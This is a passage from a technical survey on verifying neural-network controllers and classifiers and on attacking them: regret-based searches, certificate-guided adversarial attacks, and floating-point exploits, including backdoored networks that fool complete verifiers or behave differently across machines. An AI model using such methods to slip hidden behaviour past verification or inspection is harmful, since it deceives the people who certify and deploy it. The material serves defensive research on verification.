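Finding no violation within eight or ten steps also doesn't rule out one in a longer run. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this in whiRL 2.0 with k-induction. It searches for a stretch of k steps that ends in a violation but may begin in any state, including states the system never reaches. Any longer run with a violation would have to contain such a stretch. If there is none, and shorter runs are also safe, the property holds for runs of any length. With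 this and related techniques, whiRL 2.0 proved properties that the first version could not, for the same three systems.

### MetaOpt and the gap to the optimum

whiRL gives yes-or-no answers, so its user has to decide beforehand what counts as bad. For throughput or delay, it's often more useful to know how much better the system could have done. Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*, answer this question with a tool called MetaOpt. They applied it to heuristics, which are hand-written rules that give up some quality for speed, and not to neural networks.

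One of these heuristics routes traffic on Microsoft's wide-area network. It sends every small demand along the shortest path and optimises only the rest. Suppose node 1 must send 100 units to node 2 and 50 units to node 3, and node 2 must send 100 units to node 3. The direct links from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 can carry 100 units each, and a longer path from 1 to 3 can carry 50. The heuristic sends the small demand through node 2, which takes up half of both direct links. Only 50 units of each large demand then get through, so the network delivers 150 units in total. Sending the small demand along the longer path would deliver all 250.

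MetaOpt looks for the demands that make this gap as large as possible:

max over D of [ H′(D) − H(D) ],

where D is the set of demands, H′(D) is the most traffic that any routing can deliver, and H(D) is what the heuristic delivers. The problem has two levels because both of these values come from optimisations of their own. If a solver chose all the variables at once, it could widen the gap by giving the heuristic a poor routing that the heuristic would never pick. MetaOpt prevents this by replacing the heuristic's optimisation with conditions that only its actual solution satisfies. The optimal side needs no such conditions, since widening the gap already means finding the best routing there.

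On a network with 197 nodes, MetaOpt found demands for which the heuristic delivered less traffic than the optimum, with a gap equal to 33.9 per cent of total link capacity. Restricting the search to realistic demands, in which large flows stay local, reduced the gap only to 33.4 per cent. The search splits large networks into parts to save time, so even larger gaps may exist. The failures shared a pattern of small demands between distant nodes. When Namyar and colleagues changed the heuristic to optimise those demands too, the gap shrank by a factor of up to 12.5.

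MetaOpt also found packet sequences that make the SP-PIFO scheduler delay its highest-priority packets three times as long as an ideal scheduler would. Meier and colleagues had already warned that an attacker could send this scheduler packets in a harmful order, and a solver can work out that order in advance.

### Why regret is a better target than low reward

The gap that MetaOpt maximises is a form of regret, the difference between what a policy achieves in a situation and the best achievable in the same situation. If J(π, e) is the total reward of policy π under a sequence of network conditions e, then

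R(e) = max over π′ of J(π′, e) − J(π, e).

Suppose a controller scores 10 out of a possible 12 during an outage, and 40 out of a possible 90 on a usable link. A search for low reward returns the outage, although a perfect controller would gain only 2 points there. A search for high regret returns the usable link, where the controller's decisions lose 50 points and the developer has a fault to fix. An attacker who can cut the link doesn't need to study the controller. High regret matters to attackers who can only disturb the link, or who want the victim to blame the controller.

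The idea predates its use on the controllers discussed next. Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, trained a search network to find conditions in which a protocol performs badly although good performance is possible. Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026), in *AdvNet*, maximise the gap between a protocol and a chosen reference. Hè and colleagues describe both as searches for low raw reward, which matches neither description. *AdvNet* covers 27 hand-designed congestion-control implementations, and its search exposed a Linux kernel bug that can make a connection stop sending until a timer expires.

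### Is formal verification impractical here?

Hè and colleagues at Princeton University built ReGuard, a tool that searches for high-regret conditions without a formal model. They argue that verification is impractical for learned controllers in a closed loop, because a verifier needs an explicit description of both the policy and the network. For Sage, the description would have to cover the neural network, the Linux kernel's timing of packets, the queues and a changing link over hundreds of round trips.

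whiRL's results show that this is too sweeping. Pensieve is one of ReGuard's own test systems, and whiRL checked both of its requirements over as many as eight decisions in at most about an hour. It needed no packet-level model because its loose rules covered every way the link could respond. *Canopy* (2024) offers another counterexample. Its certificates for a learned congestion controller come from passing whole ranges of measurements through the network at once and checking that every resulting action is acceptable.

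Even so, these successes are limited. A full Pensieve session has 48 chunks, and whiRL timed out on one Aurora property at nine steps. Ladner and colleagues report that the designers of a contest benchmark on adaptive video streaming had to simplify the networks and specifications because the originals were hard to verify. The proofs also concern the controller's decisions, and none bounds how much throughput it loses compared with a better controller. The argument for searching instead is sound when the question is throughput loss on real software.

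### ReGuard's search and what it found

ReGuard trains a second neural network to choose the conditions. At each step:

1. The search network sets the next conditions. For Sage these are the link's bandwidth, loss and delay, for Pensieve the bandwidth, and for Park the size and arrival time of the next job.
2. ReGuard runs the controller and a set of reference policies separately under identical conditions. Sage competes with three established congestion controllers: BBR, Cubic and NewReno.
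3. The gap between the best reference and the controller becomes the search network's reward.

The table shows the average gaps. Hè and colleagues report Pensieve's only on a logarithmic scale.

| Controller | ReGuard | Best other search | Normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 63.8% | 40.7% (random) | 1.7% |
| Park | 43.5% | 7.1% (Gilad and colleagues' method) | 0.3% |
| Pensieve (log scale) | 4.84 | 4.00 (random) | 1.09 |

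Hè and colleagues summarise these results as performance losses of 43 to 64 per cent for all three controllers, but the percentages come only from Sage and Park. Park's largest gap was 203.8 per cent, so its figures probably measure how much longer jobs took, not the share of performance lost. Random search did well on Sage, which suggests an attacker could considerably degrade Sage's performance without a trained search network.

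Sage's weakness is slow recovery. When the bandwidth dropped suddenly from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut the number of packets it allows in transit from 261 to 11 and took 9.15 seconds to get back to half the earlier number. BBR did so in 0.05 seconds. After the longest period of low bandwidth, Sage still needed 1.85 seconds to exceed 100 packets, while BBR passed 1,000 in 0.95 seconds. An attacker might exploit this by flooding the link in short bursts, since the harm would outlast each burst. However, ReGuard sets the bandwidth directly, and Hè and colleagues did not test whether competing traffic could produce the same drops.

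Park's weakness may be easier to trigger, because any client can submit jobs. In one example, short bursts of large jobs alternate with streams of small ones, and Park sends 97.3 per cent of the small jobs to slow servers. Across all of ReGuard's scenarios, one slow server received 76.3 per cent of the jobs, compared with 5.6 per cent normally, even though at least one fast server was idle in 98 per cent of the steps.

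Pensieve chose too high a quality when bandwidth was scarce. In one trace, it picked a bitrate of at least 1,200 kilobits per second in 10.4 per cent of the scarce-bandwidth steps, while the reference almost never did. This is consistent with whiRL's proof about very poor links, which covers a separately trained version and rules out only an unbroken series of such choices.

### What ReGuard's guarantee assumes

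Apart from measurement noise, each gap that ReGuard measures is a lower bound on the worst-case regret. The bound holds however poor the search is, because missing a worse scenario only makes the measured gap an underestimate. A weak reference has the same effect, since a better one could only widen the gap in that scenario.

Hè and colleagues also prove that the scenario found is close to the true worst case:

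worst-case regret − regret found ≤ search error + reference error.

The search error is how far the search falls short of the largest gap it could have found, and the reference error is how far the best reference falls short of the ideal one in the true worst case. Neither is known in practice, so a small gap may only mean that the search failed, though a large gap is still solid evidence of a fault. Hè and colleagues acknowledge that the result is conditional and that no theorem guarantees a good outcome from this kind of training.

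For Pensieve, the choice of reference also inflates the regret. The reference tries every combination of qualities for the next few chunks, using the bandwidths that the link will actually have. A real player doesn't have this information in advance, so part of the regret would remain even with a better controller.

Regret doesn't always exclude outages, either. Pensieve's largest mismatch came at a bandwidth of 0.001 megabits per second, where it chose the highest quality and the reference chose the lowest. At that speed, a four-second chunk takes about 20 minutes to download at the lowest quality and nearly five hours at the highest. Nobody could watch the video in either case, but the regret is very large because Pensieve's reward subtracts points for every second of stalling. An operator has to exclude such cases by setting a minimum bandwidth for the search, which ReGuard allows.

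### Runtime rules

ReGuard also uses its scenarios to protect the controller without retraining it. It compares the controller's decisions with those of the successful reference and labels each risky state "back off" or "push harder". It then learns short, threshold-based rules from these labels. One rule for Sage applies when packet loss has just surged and the delivery rate is very low but delays are still short. These are signs that Sage has slowed down too much, so the rule raises Sage's sending rate slightly. When no rule applies, the controller's decision stands.

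One round of rules closed 85 per cent of the gap on Pensieve, 80 per cent on Sage and 79 per cent on Park, on scenarios that ReGuard had not used to learn the rules. Performance under normal conditions improved slightly, whereas retraining often made it worse. Hè and colleagues then ran the search again on the protected controllers and added what it found to the training data for new rules. After three rounds, the gap the search could find on Sage had fallen from 63.8 to 3.8 per cent.

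The 3.8 per cent is also a lower bound, because it reflects only what one search method could still find. Scenarios from other methods give some idea of what that method might miss. On scenarios generated by Indago, a rival tool, the first round of rules closed only 22 per cent of the gap for Pensieve and 36 per cent for Park.

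## Attacks guided by robustness certificates

Besides proofs and counterexamples, many verification methods report how far an input can change before the guarantee no longer holds. An attacker can use that distance to decide where to search. The known attacks of this kind target models that label images, parts of images or the nodes of a graph. Similar guarantees exist for policies.

A certified radius for an input is a distance r such that no change smaller than r alters the model's output. It cannot exceed d, the distance to the nearest input with a different output. A complete solver can find d itself, as with the false reading 0.9 away from the true one in the one-variable example, but only for networks of limited size. The two main methods that need less computation, interval bounds and randomised smoothing, give an r below d.

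### Interval bounds

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, pass a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Each input number starts as an interval with centre μ and half-width w = ε. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b and w′ = |W|·w,

where |W| contains the weights without their minus signs. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. At the output, the lowest possible score of the chosen label minus the highest possible score of each other label gives a lower bound on the margin. If all these differences are positive, the budget ε is safe. Repeating the calculation with larger and smaller budgets finds the largest one that passes, which is the certified radius.

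One such calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice. It has the same weakness that produced the first spurious counterexample, where the margin was h = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x). Within ε of x = 0, each neuron's output lies between 0 and ε, so the lower bound on h is 1.5 − 2ε, which is positive for ε below 0.75. The true margin is 1.5 − |x|, which reaches zero at a distance of 1.5, so the certified radius is half the true distance.

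Since such errors build up in deep networks, Gowal and colleagues trained networks to keep their interval bounds tight. Still, when every colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph could change by up to 8 of 255 levels, their best network left 68 per cent of the test images either misclassified or without a proof. For a reduced-size version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, the figure was 94 per cent when each value could change by only one level.

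### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size because it treats the network as a black box. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and return the label the network gives most often. The robustness guarantee applies to this procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original network.

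Suppose that the network gives the most frequent label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. The certified radius is

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. If the network is surer of its label, with 0.99 and 0.01, R rises to 1.16.

The formula works because a small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. A shift of size δ can lower the top label's probability to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ). In the first example, this bound reaches one half at δ = 0.64, where another label could become the top one. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because some network with the same two probabilities would fail just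 beyond R. The actual network may be more robust than that worst case, so R can be well below the true distance.

Distance here means the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white or to change each of 1,000 pixels by 8 of 255 brightness levels.

The probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9 per cent. Sampling is also slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 samples each took more than 1,500 hours on graphics processors. *RRISE* instead trains a second network to predict the radii, then calibrates the predictions so that they hold with high probability. Faster certification would also help an attacker who needs a new certificate at every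 step of a search.

### Jumping forward and stepping back

No attack exists within an input's certified radius, so an attacker can skip that region. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this in its Certification Aware Attack. The first stage jumps past each certified region until the label changes. The resulting attack has its own certified radius, within which every input has the same wrong label. The second stage can therefore move the input back towards the original by almost that distance and still have an attack, which makes the change smaller and harder to detect.

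In a one-input example, the model's label changes at 3 and the original input is 0. Each certificate covers half the true distance to the boundary, as in the interval example, and each step of the search moves forward by at least 1.

| Input | True distance to the boundary | Certified radius | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 | forward 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | forward 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | forward 1 |
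| 3.5 (attack) | 0.5 | 0.25 | back 0.25 |
| 3.25 (attack) | 0.25 | 0.125 | back 0.125 |
| 3.125 (attack) | 0.125 | 0.0625 | stop, or continue |

The search reaches 3.125 in five moves, while a search with fixed steps of 0.125 would need 25. The certificates shrink near the boundary, so without the minimum step the search would approach 3 in ever smaller steps and never cross it.

To attack an image, the attacker also needs a direction to search in. The first stage follows the gradient that narrows the gap between the two most frequent labels, and each step goes slightly further than the certificates require. The search stores all earlier certificates so that it does not re-enter a region it has already ruled out. The second stage moves straight back towards the original image while staying inside the regions certified for the wrong label. The attack therefore keeps the first wrong label it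 finds and can miss a closer attack with a different label.

Cullen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the altered image has a certified radius above zero, since an image without one might prompt an inspection. (*Breaking certified defenses*, from 2020, had already shown that mislabelled images can receive large certificates.)

Tighter certificates make the jumps more efficient. If the certificate at 0 had been exact, the first jump would have landed on the boundary. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proposes a better radius that also accounts for how quickly the original network's output can change. That would give defenders a stronger guarantee for the same model, but the boundary would not move, and an attacker could reach it sooner.

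Two earlier attacks used certificates to decide what to attack rather than how far to move the input. Qu, Li and Wang (2023), in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, attacked models that label every pixel, for example as road or pedestrian. They computed a certified radius for each pixel and concentrated on pixels with small radii, whose labels are easier to change. In some tests, the drop in accuracy was 50% larger than with PGD, a gradient attack. Wang, Pang and Dong (2023), in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, applied the same idea to networks that label the nodes of a graph.

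### Results on image classifiers

Cullen and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers of MNIST digits and of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, at two noise levels. The attacker knew the noise level, σ, and could compute gradients through the smoothed model. The baselines were PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and, except on ImageNet, AutoAttack. For the main attacks, they chose the settings that gave the smallest attacks with a success rate above 90 per cent. Where no setting reached 90 per cent, they chose the one with the highest success rate.

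PGD was the strongest competitor overall. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the certificate-guided attack and the second for PGD.

| Images | σ | Success rate | Share of smallest attacks | Median size | Median time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 73% / 19% | 2.02 / 2.17 | 0.34 / 2.04 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% / 99% | 97% / 3% | 2.23 / 2.62 | 1.22 / 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 87% / 4% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.53 / 2.17 |
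| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% / 99% | 92% / 3% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 0.86 / 2.15 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 84% / 13% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 4.49 / 51.46 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% / 91% | 63% / 35% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 5.21 / 50.49 |

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the new attack succeeded about as often as PGD, took a quarter of the time and produced the smallest change on 87 per cent of the successfully attacked images. The typical reduction in size was modest, from 0.92 to 0.83. DeepFool was faster still, at 0.08 seconds, but its median change was almost three times as large.

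The ImageNet results are harder to interpret. The attack was about ten times as fast as PGD there, but at σ = 0.5 it failed on 37 per cent of the images, compared with 18 per cent for PGD. The share of smallest attacks must exclude these failures, because the attack had the smallest result in 84 per cent of the cases counted but succeeded on only 63 per cent of the images. The median sizes also cover only each method's own successes, so if the new attack succeeded mainly on easier images, that alone would lower its median. The choice of settings was less reliable as well, since Cullen and colleagues could tune PGD on only 50 ImageNet images, compared with 500 for their own attack. They suspect that a wider range of settings, especially for the largest allowed step, would raise their attack's success rate.

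It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the certificates. PGD in this comparison has no second stage that shrinks a finished attack. An attacker could add one without certificates by using binary search to find a point between the original image and the attack where the label changes. Comparing the new attack with PGD plus this step would isolate the value of the certificates, but the published results do not include this comparison.

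In further experiments on CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, a method meant to enlarge certified radii, the certificate-guided attack's lead over PGD shrank as the noise increased. At σ = 0.25, both attacks always succeeded, and the certificate-guided attack found the smallest perturbation on 76 per cent of images. At σ = 1.0, the certificate-guided attack succeeded on 59 per cent of images and found the smallest perturbation on 43 per cent, compared with 98 and 39 per cent for PGD. The certified radii of these networks were unusually small, and at σ = 0.25 the typical attack was 24 times as large as the radius, so the certificates couldn't shorten the search by much.

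The attack also beat PGD on a model certified with interval bounds, but the model was a small four-layer digit classifier, and the researchers did not fully explore either attack's settings. The evidence that the method works beyond randomised smoothing is therefore weak.

Each successful attack lies outside the certified radius of the original image, where the guarantee does not apply, so none of these attacks breaks a certificate. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the median attack was 56 per cent larger than the certified radius, compared with 72 per cent for PGD. For a typical image, the nearest possible attack therefore lies between 1 and 1.56 times the certified radius. Developers can use this range to see how much a better certificate could increase the radius.

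### Access to certificates and later responses

An attacker with the full model can compute certificates without the developer's help. With randomised smoothing, the attacker needs only σ and the frequency of each label under noise. A rough guess at σ can be enough, since overestimating it by half still produced smaller attacks in some of Cullen and colleagues' tests. Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates and label frequencies confidential, which would mainly hinder outsiders who can only query the model.

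The main follow-up comes from the same group, and no independent replication appears to exist. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that users misread certificates. The radius is the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is right. If an attacker has already altered the image, the certificate may measure the distance back to the correct label. In the paper's extreme example, a classifier gives every image the same label with probability 0.75, and all its outputs have certificates even though most are wrong.

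They also respond to the objection that a partial guarantee is better than none. They accept this in principle but expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other protections. They offer no measurements to support this prediction, but their technical point holds either way, because a certificate cannot show whether someone has tampered with the input.

### Certified radii for policies

Smoothing carries over directly to a policy with a few discrete actions. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) adds noise to the observation many times and counts how often the network prefers each action. Putting the shares of the top two actions into Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a certified radius for that decision.

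An earlier method, *CROP* (2021), averages the network's estimates of future reward instead of counting votes. This requires knowing the highest and lowest values the network can produce. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the same averages give a radius of 0.007 if the values range from −10 to 10, and 0.086 if they range from −3.5 to 3.5. *CROP* estimates the range from sample runs, so if the runs miss an extreme value, the radius is too large. A certificate-guided search could then skip real attacks.

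Certifying each decision separately has another drawback. A single uncertified step can make the guarantee for the whole run useless, even if a mistake there would do no harm. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore certify the total reward. Their attacker has one budget B for the entire run, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes over all steps, and can save it for the steps that matter most. The policy adds fresh noise to every observation. If it reaches a given total reward with probability p when nobody interferes, then under any attack within the budget it does so with probability at least

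Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

A policy that normally wins 95 per cent of its games would still win at least 87 per cent with B = σ/2, 74 per cent with B = σ and 36 per cent with B = 2σ. The proof is harder than it is for images because the attacker sees how the policy reacts to earlier noise and can adapt.

Kumar and colleagues tested small control tasks and Atari games. The guaranteed reward exceeded what undefended policies earned under attack in Cartpole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and in a version of Pong that ends after one point. For full games of Pong, the guarantee became too weak to be useful.

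Later work strengthens such guarantees. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) certifies total reward under several measures of the size of a change. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) defines the certified radius as the largest attack budget that cannot push the policy's average reward below a fixed threshold. Training the policy to enlarge this radius raised the guaranteed reward to as much as twice that of earlier methods.

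Smoothing often makes a policy worse at its task. Sun and colleagues found that, with no attacker present, four policies smoothed only after training scored between 0.25 and 0.42, where an ordinary policy scores 1. One version of their own method, which adds a denoiser, scored 0.99. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which trains groups of agents to reach their goals without colliding, reports certificates for smoothed policies but deploys the unsmoothed ones, because smoothing cut the success rate to about 65 per cent without an attack. Those certificates guarantee nothing about the deployed policies, and an attacker who relied on them could miss attacks.

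### Prospects for the attack on policies

No one appears to have published a test of the Certification Aware Attack on a policy. The strongest tests of smoothed policies use gradients and noise instead. Kumar and colleagues attacked their smoothed policies and found them far more robust than the certificates guaranteed, but could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that weak attacks were at least part of the explanation. They added smoothing noise to the observation before computing each gradient, so that the attack targeted the policy's behaviour under noise. Against their own smoothed policies, ordinary PGD cut the reward by an average of 24 per cent across three Atari games, while the modified attack cut it by 62 per cent. In Freeway, the score fell from 34 to 32 with ordinary PGD and to 6.6 with the modified attack.

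An attacker could in principle use the certificate-guided search against a single decision with discrete actions, since the radius comes from the same formula. Smaller changes would be especially useful against a policy when one budget has to cover the whole run. Under Kumar and colleagues' definition, n changes of size c use up √n · c of the budget, so a budget of B allows (B/c)² of them. If the reduction in size on CIFAR-10, from 0.92 to 0.83, carried over to a policy, the attacker could tamper with about 23 per cent more steps. However, the search took half a second even on small photographs, which is too slow for a policy that acts several times a second, so the attacker would have to work out the changes in advance.

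Certificates for total reward are less useful for guiding attacks because they rule out budgets too small to cause a given loss but don't show which steps to attack. Each one also takes a lot of computation, and Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 runs for theirs.

A simpler use of certificates would be in planning. The model-checking attacks described earlier need a list of the actions an attacker can cause in each state. If a state's certified radius exceeds the attacker's budget for a single step, that list contains only the policy's normal action, so the attacker can skip the search there. The remaining states still have to go through the planner, because a small radius shows that a decision may be easy to change but doesn't show that changing it would help the attacker.

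## Attacks on systems that have passed verification

A safety proof applies to a mathematical description of a system. The description consists of a network that uses exact arithmetic, a set of allowed observations and, for behaviour over time, a model of the environment. The deployed system never matches this description perfectly, and an attacker can exploit the differences even when the proof is correct.

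The table shows what an attacker must control to exploit each kind of difference, and how much risk remains if nobody designed the network to deceive a verifier.

| Gap | What the attacker must control | Risk with an honest maker |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding errors | The weights, or inputs at the very edge of what the verifier accepts | Very low in tests so far |
| Differences between machines | The weights, and often the choice of hardware or software | Low, except in borderline cases |
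| Stable but wrong answers | Inputs, with changes larger than the certified radius | Substantial |
| Unrealistic budget or environment model | Sensors or surroundings | Substantial |

The experiments on rounding, machines and certificates all used classifiers, mostly of small images. The same mechanisms apply to policies, but the success rates may differ.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Most verifiers treat the numbers in a network as real numbers with unlimited digits. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of each operation. The 64-bit format has 53 binary digits, so above 2^53 (about 9 quadrillion) it can no longer represent every whole number. The sum 2^53 + 1 rounds back to 2^53, which means that the order of operations matters:

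- (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0
- (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

Exact arithmetic gives 1 both times. In the 32-bit format that neural networks usually use by default, the same thing happens at 2^24, or about 17 million.

Rounding also affects ordinary numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. It computes x/(|x| + 1), which in exact arithmetic never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to 0.93749994. A neuron may add thousands of products, and the rounding error depends on the order of addition, which varies between processors and software libraries. The same network can therefore produce slightly different scores on different machines.

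### Failing inputs inside regions declared safe

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these small errors to find failures where a complete verifier had ruled them out. The verifier was MIPVerify, the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues, and the targets were two small classifiers, one for MNIST digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack used the verifier itself as a guide:

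1. Jia and Rinard darkened a test image until the verifier only just declared it safe. Darkening it by another ten-millionth would have changed the verdict.
2. They used the verifier to find an input within the budget whose margin was almost as low as possible. This margin was positive but tiny.
3. They made random changes of up to two ten-millionths to parts of that input, until rounding errors pushed the margin below zero.

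They tried this on 32 images per classifier and five ways of running each network, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. In 18 of these, the input from the second step was enough without any random changes. The most vulnerable implementation was a fast method of computing image filters that makes larger rounding errors, where the attack succeeded in 32 of 64 cases. Many of the unsuccessful attempts ended because the verifier ran out of time.

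This attacker needs the weights but doesn't have to change them. However, the attacker chooses both the starting image and the altered one. To exploit a rounding error against a robot, an attacker would need the true sensor readings to lie almost exactly at the edge of the safe region, and can rarely arrange that.

CROWN, a less precise forerunner of α,β-CROWN that uses linear bounds without splitting, resisted the attack better. It proved 29 of the 32 original digit images safe but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify such borderline cases. But when Jia and Rinard could also choose the weights and layers, they built a small network that CROWN certified as safe and that failed in all five implementations.

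### A backdoor that a complete verifier missed

An attacker who controls the weights can add a backdoor instead of searching for borderline cases. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) adds one to a digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues had verified. The trigger is a slight brightening of the top left pixel, which is black in every MNIST image. When the pixel is bright enough, the network shifts its answer by one, so a 3 becomes a 4.

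The backdoor depends on a sum like the one with 2^53. The deployed network adds the numbers in an order that preserves the 1, so the trigger works. The solver inside the verifier rounds the 1 away, so in its calculation the backdoor never activates. MIPVerify therefore reported that an attacker could fool the network on 4.38 per cent of test images, the same as for the clean version. The correct figure was 100 per cent, because the trigger needs a change of only 0.05 and the attacker was allowed up to 0.1. A simpler version of the construction fooled MIPVerify with each of three solvers.

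Running the verifier again would not help a buyer who receives such a network. A more precise verifier would stop this particular backdoor, but Zombori and colleagues point out that an attacker could then design a network whose behaviour depends on a rounding error that verifier does not make.

Zombori and colleagues propose randomly changing every weight by up to about one part in a billion. This left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11 per cent but disrupted the exact cancellation the backdoor depends on. About half the time, the change permanently disables the backdoor. Otherwise the backdoor still works, but the verifier can usually detect it. In one such network, verification exposed the backdoor on 98.3 per cent of test images. A certifying body could approve the altered network instead of the original, so that a disabled backdoor stays disabled. They offer this as a defence against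 their own attack only, and expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

### Rounding in honestly trained networks

Whether rounding endangers proofs about networks that nobody has manipulated is a separate question. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined it using a certifier that Murray had helped to develop. This tool computes a number L, an upper limit on how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. It certifies an input x with margin m(x) if

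m(x) > L·ε.

If the margin is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the input passes with 0.5 to spare. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, and its developers have proved its code correct, but it doesn't account for rounding in the network. Since L usually overstates the real change, the certificates have some slack, which might be enough to cover the rounding errors.

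Murray searched three 32-bit image classifiers for false certificates and found them at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far below the standard budgets of 0.141 to 0.3. At those budgets, a gradient attack on every certified test image found no false certificates.

Murray then altered the weights so that large numbers cancelled out in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors about a million times larger than before. In the example above, an error of one millionth would grow to 1, which is more than the 0.5 to spare. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33 per cent accurate, compared with 98.40 before, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. The attack refuted 24 of these certificates. It also refuted 204 for a classifier of clothing and 370 for a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, or 7.9 per cent of the CIFAR-10 model's certificates.

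Rounding therefore seems to pose little risk to an honest developer of a small 32-bit network, although a gradient attack can miss failures. The result may not hold at lower precision. With 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at radii of 0.0004 to 0.009, and Murray did not repeat the test on ordinary images at the standard budgets. An honest developer who builds on someone else's network also faces the risk that its weights have been altered.

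Ordinary bugs in the verifier may be a greater danger to honest makers. Besides the false proofs on networks with hidden counterexamples, Zhou and colleagues describe a case from the 2023 contest in which the verifier Marabou marked every property in a set of image-classifier tasks as proved. The result later turned out to be wrong because of problems with an external solver. Some verifiers now produce proofs that a separate program can check, and the organisers of the annual contest hope eventually to require this of every tool.

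### One network on different machines

Some verifiers guard against rounding errors in their own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This guarantees that the bounds contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. In 2025, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity proved that the deployed network's output can still fall outside these bounds.

For example, a verifier that computes (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 gets 1, while a device that computes (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 gets 0 because of rounding. The verifier's bound is correct for exact arithmetic but doesn't contain the deployed result.

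Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit this difference. Murray describes the backdoor's trigger as the environment in which the network runs, such as its order of addition or numerical precision, rather than the input. The network can behave normally on one machine and give wrong answers on another. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

The attacker must control the weights and know enough about the target machine to distinguish it from others. A dishonest supplier may control the hardware or software, which makes this easier. An inspector who tests the network on a different machine may see nothing wrong. Fixing the order of addition for the inspection doesn't help unless the deployed system uses the same order. Many systems split sums across parallel processors, and the order can then vary from run to run. Zombori and colleagues note that a verifier would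 have to cover every possible order, and the number of orders can grow exponentially.

Verification results can also differ between machines when nobody is attacking. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the contest twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth. The looser rule turned 433 reported proofs into errors across all the tools in the main track. SobolBox accounted for 382 of them, and α,β-CROWN had no errors under either rule. A policy whose proof depends on a margin of a millionth is a poor candidate for deployment.

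### Proofs for the arithmetic that actually runs

The simplest precaution is to leave a safety margin, for example by verifying a budget of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because the margin comes with no guarantee, and an attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors larger than any fixed margin. Murray's results suggest that a margin would usually be enough for a 32-bit network whose weights weren't chosen to exploit rounding errors, but a buyer can't tell from the margin alone whether they were.

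A more reliable approach is to calculate how large the rounding errors can be. Murray's new certifier adds this to its test:

m(x) > L·ε + E,

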